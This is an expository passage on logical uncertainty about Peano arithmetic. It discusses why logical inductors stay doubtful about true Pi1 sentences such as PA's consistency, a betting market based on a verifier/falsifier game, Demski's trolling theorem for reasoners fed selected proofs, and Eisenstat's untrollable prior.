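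### Expecting every instance and doubting the generalisation

Let c be the limiting credence in "PA is consistent". By non-dogmatism, c lies strictly between 0 and 1. For any computable function f, exactly one of the following is true for each n:

- PA is consistent.
- Some proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols.
- PA is inconsistent, but every proof of a contradiction has more than f(n) symbols.

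PA proves that exactly one of the three sentences holds, so by Theorem 4.5.1 the sum of their credences on day n tends to 1. The first credence tends to c and the second to 0, so the third tends to 1 − c.

| Sentence about PA | Limit of the credence on day n |
|---|---|
| No proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols | 1 |
| Some proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols | 0 |
| PA is inconsistent, but every proof of a contradiction has more than f(n) symbols | 1 − c |
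| PA is consistent | c |

If c is 0.9, for example, the market eventually has a credence of about 0.1 that a contradiction exists, but almost no credence that one exists with f(n) or fewer symbols. This is true for any computable function f, however fast it grows, so the remaining doubt concerns contradictions longer than f(n) symbols.

This is possible because coherence with PA puts the whole 0.1 of credence on nonstandard worlds, in which the shortest proof of a contradiction is longer than f(n) for every ordinary n. If the 0.1 were spread over contradictions of particular ordinary lengths, a large enough bound would cover nearly all of it.

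The two sides of the Gaifman equation for "PA is consistent" are therefore c and 1. A logical inductor can satisfy all the theorems about instances and still violate the equation, because each of those theorems covers only the numbers up to some bound.

A trader cannot avoid this problem by betting only on standard numbers. In the LessWrong thread *how much is known about the inference rules of logical*, Donald Hobson replies that no formula is true of all the standard numbers and false of all the nonstandard ones. Suppose some formula N(x) were, in a structure that satisfies PA and contains nonstandard elements. N would hold of 0, and it would hold of x + 1 whenever it held of x, because adding 1 to a standard number gives another standard number. By PA's induction axiom for N, N would then hold of every element, including the nonstandard ones, which contradicts the assumption.

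A trader therefore can't buy a share in "there is a contradiction of standard length". Any sentence meant to express this either sets a particular bound on the length, in which case the market already prices it near 0, or also allows nonstandard lengths.

### Is the remaining doubt reasonable?

Garrabrant and colleagues defend the doubt as a form of open-mindedness. The deductive process never produces evidence against nonstandard numbers, so a reasoner who knows only its output has no basis for excluding them. They compare a logical inductor to a human philosopher who says that a particular search for a contradiction in PA will fail, but who raises the possibility of nonstandard numbers when asked whether PA is consistent in general.

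The doubt also has a practical use. By Theorem 4.7.2, a logical inductor over PA that is conditioned on a sentence becomes a logical inductor over PA plus that sentence. Someone convinced that PA is consistent can condition on its consistency and get a reasoner that is certain of it, with the same guarantees for the enlarged theory. Someone studying what would follow if PA were inconsistent can condition on its inconsistency instead, but this requires the original inductor's limiting credence in "PA is inconsistent" to be above 0.

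One can also see the doubt as a failure to learn a plain truth about numbers. A logical inductor comes to expect that every particular search for a contradiction in PA will fail, however long it lasts, and "PA is consistent" means only that all of them will fail. The credence of 0.1 in an inconsistency therefore doesn't prepare the reasoner for anything that could happen. Hutter and colleagues hold that a good prior should make it possible to confirm universal hypotheses over the natural numbers in the limit. A logical inductor can't do this for any unprovable Π1 sentence.

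The caution is also selective, because in the limit a logical inductor over PA assigns probability 1 to every axiom of PA, including all the induction axioms. Someone who accepts that all these axioms are true of the numbers has an excellent reason to accept that PA is consistent, since true sentences can't imply a contradiction. It seems odd to assign probability 1 to each axiom but a lower probability to the claim that they are consistent.

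A defender can reply that this argument needs the single claim "all the axioms of PA are true", which arithmetic can't state because, by Tarski's theorem, it can't express truth for all its sentences at once. Here again, the logical inductor is certain of each instance, in this case each axiom, without being certain of the generalisation. This explains the oddity but doesn't remove it, because a person who understands the axioms can go on to conclude that they are all true.

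The problem also affects evidence from outside arithmetic, as it does under Demski's prior. A logical inductor is non-dogmatic, so it gives positive limiting probability to the earlier sentence, which says that the only non-black raven is the one whose number encodes the smallest proof of a contradiction in PA. Its credence in "all ravens are black" therefore levels off below 1.

The logical inductor still learns to predict individual ravens. "All ravens are black" is also consistent with PA, so its limiting probability is positive, not 0 as in Laplace's result. The probability that the first n ravens are all black can never fall below this. Since these probabilities decrease towards a positive limit as n grows, the ratio of each to the one before tends to 1. That ratio is the probability that the next raven is black, given that all the previous ones were.

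The case for caution is fairly strong for a reasoner whose only source of information is a list of theorems. It is weaker as a guide to what people should believe about PA, because they usually accept PA based on an understanding of the numbers that also supports its consistency. The low credences in some other true Π1 sentences are harder to defend as caution. A reasoner with a limiting credence of 0.01 in a true generalisation assigns nearly all its probability to there being a nonstandard counterexample, even though every instance it checks succeeds.

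### Changing what a share pays

The market pays for a share only after a proof, so a share in an unprovable truth never pays. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, propose a market with a different rule. They start with claims that evidence can refute but not verify, such as "Bob is immortal". A share in this claim could pay $1 immediately, and the holder would have to return the dollar if Bob died. If the claim were a true Π1 sentence, the holder would never have to return it.

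The general version replaces proof with a game between a Verifier and a Falsifier, adapted from the work of the logician Jaakko Hintikka. If a computation can check a sentence, the Verifier wins $1 if the sentence is true and the Falsifier wins $1 if it is false. For "there is an x with φ(x)", the Verifier chooses a finite set of numbers, and the game continues with the claim that at least one of them satisfies φ. For "for every x, φ(x)", the Falsifier chooses a finite set, and the game continues with the claim that all of them satisfy φ. The price of a sentence is what traders will pay to play as the Verifier.

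Under these rules, the Falsifier challenges "PA is consistent" by choosing a finite set of numbers, and the Verifier wins if none of them codes a proof of a contradiction. Since PA is consistent, the Verifier wins whatever the Falsifier chooses. A share in the sentence is therefore worth $1 to its holder, even though PA never proves it. Nonstandard worlds don't affect this value because players can choose only ordinary numbers. A false Π1 sentence can also earn the Verifier $1 if the Falsifier's set contains no counterexample.

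Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh present this as an alternative to logical induction, which they criticise for ignoring how "there is an x with φ(x)" relates to the individual sentences φ(n). This criticism is slightly too strong, because a logical inductor over PA is coherent in the limit and so gives the "there is" sentence at least as much credence as any of its instances. However, it isn't required to make the sentence no more probable than the limit of the probabilities of its finite disjunctions.

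They also object that logical induction takes a theory such as PA as given without explaining why anyone should trust it. They would prefer a market in which a theory gains trust because traders who rely on it make money. This would suit someone who thinks the consistency of PA is a discovery about numbers rather than an optional axiom.

It is harder to assign probabilities to sentences with more quantifiers. Checking a sentence using only the numbers up to t, and increasing t each day, can fail. The false sentence "there is an x that is at least as large as every y" passes this test every day, because t itself is the largest number considered. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that once sentences with four alternating quantifiers are included, no computable rule can assign each sentence a value that tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false. By the earlier argument about a program's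 endless guesses, two alternating quantifiers are already enough to make this impossible.

Their market therefore can't guarantee that traders will bid a sentence's price up to the probability they give it. Suppose a trader is sure that some number x makes φ(x, y) true for every y but has no idea how large x is. To win the game as the Verifier, the trader must choose a finite set that contains a suitable x, so a share in the sentence may be worth much less than $1 to them even though the sentence is true. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh connect this with constructivism, the view in the philosophy of mathematics that claiming something exists requires a way to find an example.

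The new rule removes the reason for doubting true Π1 sentences, but the desiderata still conflict, because computable prices that tend to $1 for every true Π1 sentence can't be coherent in the limit.

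## Can selected proofs mislead a reasoner who updates on them?

Gaifman inductivity assumes that a reasoner eventually sees every instance of a Π1 sentence, but doesn't specify what else it sees or in what order. A reasoner that learns from proofs also sees many other theorems, and someone else may choose their order. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski calls this person a troll and proves that a troll can push a Bayesian reasoner's credence in many sentences up and down forever by showing it only true theorems. Sam Eisenstat later found a prior and an update method that limit these swings and make the credences converge.

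### Learning an implication

Suppose a reasoner gives x a probability of 0.5, made up of 0.1 for "x and t" and 0.4 for "x and not t". It then learns that x implies t. This rules out "x and not t" but none of the cases in which x is false, so the probability of x falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. The odds of x fall from 1:1 to 1:5. In general, learning that x implies t multiplies the odds of x by P(t | x), which is 0.2 here.

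Demski's real-life example is the axiom of choice in set theory. It implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who learns of this result and finds it implausible may reasonably trust the axiom less.

But t may be a theorem that the reasoner hasn't yet recognised. Every sentence, including "not x", then implies t. The reasoner's credence in x falls even though the implication gives no real reason to doubt x.

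### The trolling theorem

Demski credits the proof of the simplest version mainly to Scott Garrabrant. It makes three assumptions about the prior P:

- A program can compute P.
- P obeys the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not". It may treat a sentence that begins with "for every" as a single unit, with no connection to its instances.
- P doesn't give probability 0 to any theorem of PA. Demski calls this weak non-dogmatism.

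The proof rests on a lemma: for any x with positive probability, PA proves some t for which P(t | x) is at most 1/2. Suppose instead that every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given x. If PA refutes a sentence, it proves the negation, so every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by computing these probabilities. No program can do this, by the same kind of diagonal argument that showed that a halting oracle can't separate certain Σ2 sets. (If the program can only approximate P, the lemma holds for any bound slightly above 1/2.)

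The troll uses the lemma as follows:

1. Search through the theorems of PA for a t with P(t | x) at most 1/2.
2. Show the reasoner "x implies t", which is a theorem because t is. The odds of x fall by at least half.
3. Repeat. The updated credences still satisfy all three assumptions, so there is always another suitable theorem unless the credence in x has already reached 0.

Ten rounds reduce even odds to 1:1,024 or less. To raise the credence in x, the troll does the same to "not x".

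The troll can make a sentence's credence swing forever only if that credence never reaches 0 or 1. Such a sentence must exist, because no program can separate all theorems from all refutable sentences. If every credence eventually reached 0 or 1, a program could separate them by waiting for that to happen, since a theorem never gets credence 0 and a refutable sentence never gets credence 1.

Demski's main theorem is about a reasoner that conditions on "PA proves t" rather than on t. The prior must again be computable and weakly non-dogmatic, and must also be coherent with GLS, a provability logic that includes the principle that whatever PA proves is true. To lower credence in x, the troll needs "PA does not refute x" to have a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and to raise it, the troll needs the same for "PA proves x".

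The lemma gives a theorem y such that, given that PA doesn't refute x, the probability that PA doesn't refute y is at most 1/2. Learning that PA proves "x implies y" at least halves the odds that PA doesn't refute x. Since x is no more probable than "PA doesn't refute x", the troll can push credence in x as low as they like.

The troll can insert such updates into any sequence of theorems, including one that eventually contains every theorem. At the nth interruption, the troll takes the first n suitable sentences, halves the odds of each at least n times, and then doubles the odds of each at least n times. The reasoner's credences in some sentences then keep returning arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

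In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski later expressed doubts about using coherence with GLS as a model of bounded rationality. But Garrabrant's version shows that the problem doesn't depend on GLS.

### A predictable troll

The troll doesn't have to search for especially damaging theorems. *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* sketches a proof, for the version with GLS, that it is enough to show "x implies t" for every theorem t in turn. The argument also works for the simpler version. After n theorems, the troll has multiplied the odds of x by

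P(t_1 and ... and t_n | x).

Suppose this product tended to some c above 0. Once it fell below 4c/3, every theorem would have probability above 3/4 given x and the theorems so far, which contradicts the lemma. So the product tends to 0, and so does the credence in x.

This happens even if the reasoner has far more computing power than the troll and grows almost sure of each new theorem before seeing its proof. It can still give probability 0 to all the theorems together, as Laplace's rule does to an endless run of successes, so its credence in x falls to 0.

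A reasoner that has already proved t doesn't change its probability for x when the troll shows it "x implies t". But Demski is more worried that a reasoner's own search could mislead it, without any troll, by finding proofs in an unlucky order. This matters even for sentences that PA can prove or disprove, because the reasoner may be badly wrong about them until it finds the proof.

A well-known theorem about Bayesian learning does not rule out selected proofs misleading such a reasoner. Gong et al. (2021) describe Joseph Doob's 1953 result that a Bayesian's credence in a hypothesis converges to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false, except on a set of data sequences with prior probability 0. A computable prior gives probability 0 to the theorems of PA all being true together, by the same argument about products, so a reasoner that will eventually see all of them is in the exceptional case.

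### Successful checks under a troll

Let U be a true Π1 sentence "for every x, φ(x)" that PA doesn't prove. The trolling theorem doesn't assume that the prior connects U with its instances. Suppose the reasoner treats U and each of its instances as independent, with probability 1/2 each. Successfully checking φ(0) then doesn't change the reasoner's credence in U.

If the reasoner first learns that U implies φ(0), its credence in U falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Successfully checking φ(0) then raises it back to 1/2, which only offsets the earlier fall. If a troll shows the reasoner ten such implications before any of the checks, its credence falls to 1/1,025, and the ten checks then restore it to 1/2. By repeating this with each further batch of ten instances, the troll can show the reasoner every implication and every instance without its credence in U ever settling.

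A better prior would include these implications from the start. If the Gaifman equation holds for U, the conditioning formula then implies that credence in U tends to 1 as long as the reasoner sees only the checks. But by the trolling theorem, unless the reasoner is already certain of U, the troll can still push its credence below 1% between any two checks by showing it other theorems. Its credence in U then doesn't tend to 1, even though every check succeeds and the reasoner eventually sees them all. Satisfying the conditional form of the Gaifman condition therefore doesn't guarantee Gaifman inductivity when the reasoner sees other theorems between the checks.

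### Eisenstat's prior

The reasoner in the trolling theorem conditions on a theorem's truth but ignores how it came to see that theorem. A remark Demski heard at MIRI suggests that this is the mistake. Someone who sees coloured balls from a pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether another person picked the balls at random or chose them to make a point.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) presents Eisenstat's solution, in which the prior is about the sequence of sentences that the reasoner will see:

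1. Give each sentence S a positive probability μ(S) of being the next one drawn, so that these probabilities add up to 1.
2. Draw a sentence. Keep it if it is consistent with the sentences kept so far, using only the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Otherwise, discard it and draw again.
3. Repeat forever. The prior probability of S is the chance that S appears somewhere in the sequence of kept sentences.
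4. When the reasoner sees its nth theorem, it conditions on "the nth sentence in the sequence is this one".

The first three steps closely resemble Demski's 2012 prior, but a program can check consistency in step 2 with truth tables. It can therefore compute the probabilities to any accuracy, rather than only approximate them in the limit.

The prior satisfies all three assumptions of the trolling theorem, so the troll could still manipulate a reasoner that conditioned only on the truth of each theorem. Step 4 prevents this because, whatever the reasoner has seen so far, S has a probability of at least μ(S) of coming next if it is consistent with those sentences. Credence in S therefore can't fall below μ(S) unless the sentences seen so far refute S, or rise above 1 − μ(not S) unless they prove it.

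For example, suppose U has ten instances that matter, and that U, the ten instances and the negations of all eleven sentences are equally likely to be drawn. Other sentences are rare enough to ignore, so μ(U) is about 1/22, or 0.045. U and its instances then start out independent, each with probability 1/2. The table compares conditioning on truth with Eisenstat's update.

| What the reasoner has seen | Credence in U, conditioning on truth | Credence in U, Eisenstat's update |
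|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| "U implies φ(0)" | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| All ten implications | 0.001 | 0.091 |
| All ten implications and five successful checks | 0.030 | 0.164 |
| All ten implications and ten successful checks | 0.500 | 0.500 |

After the ten implications, drawing the negation of any instance would refute U. Under Eisenstat's update, this happens only if such a negation is drawn before U, and U is always as likely to be drawn next as any one of them. Each successful check rules out one of these negations, so credence in U rises. After ten checks, U and "not U" are equally likely to be drawn first, and the credence is back at 1/2.

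### Why the credences settle

The lower and upper bounds alone would allow credence in a sentence S to swing between them forever. To show that the credence converges, the proof takes a finite set of sentences that includes S and carries nearly all the weight of μ. Repeated draws from μ are then almost certain to produce S before any sentence outside the set. For example, if μ(S) is 1/1,000 and the sentences outside the set have a total weight of 1/200,000, the chance of drawing one of them before S is about 0.5%.

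A finite set of sentences has only finitely many combinations of truth values, so after some finite stage the theorems the reasoner sees rule out no more of them. From then on, a new theorem can change the credence in S only through draws from outside the set, which are very unlikely to come before S is settled. Choosing a large enough finite set makes these remaining changes as small as one likes.

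The same argument shows that the limit depends only on which theorems the reasoner eventually sees, not on their order. If the reasoner eventually sees every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent with PA, and the troll can only delay convergence.

A comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* objects that the bounds protect few sentences well. Because the values of μ add up to 1, at most 100 sentences can have a μ of 0.01 or more. For every other sentence, the lower bound allows the troll to push credence below 1%. Convergence means the troll can cause only finitely many large swings, but the reasoner may be badly wrong for a long time before its credences settle. As with any coherent limit, no program can calculate in general how long this will take.

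The reasoner also never learns that a troll is choosing the theorems. It still expects the next sentence to come from μ, no matter how one-sided the previous theorems have been.

### Certainty about true Π1 sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues state that credences can't satisfy the Gaifman condition for Π1 sentences if they are coherent and computably approximable. Eisenstat's limit is coherent if the reasoner eventually sees every theorem of PA. A program can approximate the limit by listing the theorems and computing the credences more and more accurately after each one. This works even if the troll uses an order that no program could produce, because every order leads to the same limit. The limit therefore fails the Gaifman condition and can't assign probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence.

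If PA doesn't prove U, then "not U" remains consistent with everything the reasoner sees, so by the upper bound its credence in U never exceeds 1 − μ(not U). The reasoner therefore remains uncertain, even in the limit, about every true Π1 sentence that PA doesn't prove. Even if step 2 also rejected U after a failed instance, successful checks couldn't raise credence above this bound, because no finite number of them contradicts "not U".

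The reasoner isn't Gaifman-inductive, so Sawin and Demski's theorem about true Π2 sentences doesn't apply to it. Under Eisenstat's prior, each true sentence S keeps a limiting probability of at least μ(S). Some true Π1 sentences must still have very low limiting probabilities, so μ must give those sentences very little weight.

Doubt about U remains because a reasoner with this prior is certain that it will eventually see either U or "not U". If it sees only theorems of PA, neither ever appears, but it keeps expecting one of them. If it also saw every true Π1 sentence, it would become certain of them all. The impossibility result wouldn't apply in that case, because no program can list the true Π1 sentences.

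*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018) proposes a way for the reasoner to learn rules about what it will see. Its method draws programs at random, each of which accepts or rejects lists of sentences within a time limit, and keeps those that have accepted everything so far. For example, a rule might reject any list that contains both a generalisation and the negation of one of its instances. The proposal is unfinished, partly because a rule can end up rejecting both a sentence and its negation. Even a finished version couldn't become certain of every true Π1 sentence if a program could still approximate its limit and that limit were coherent with PA.
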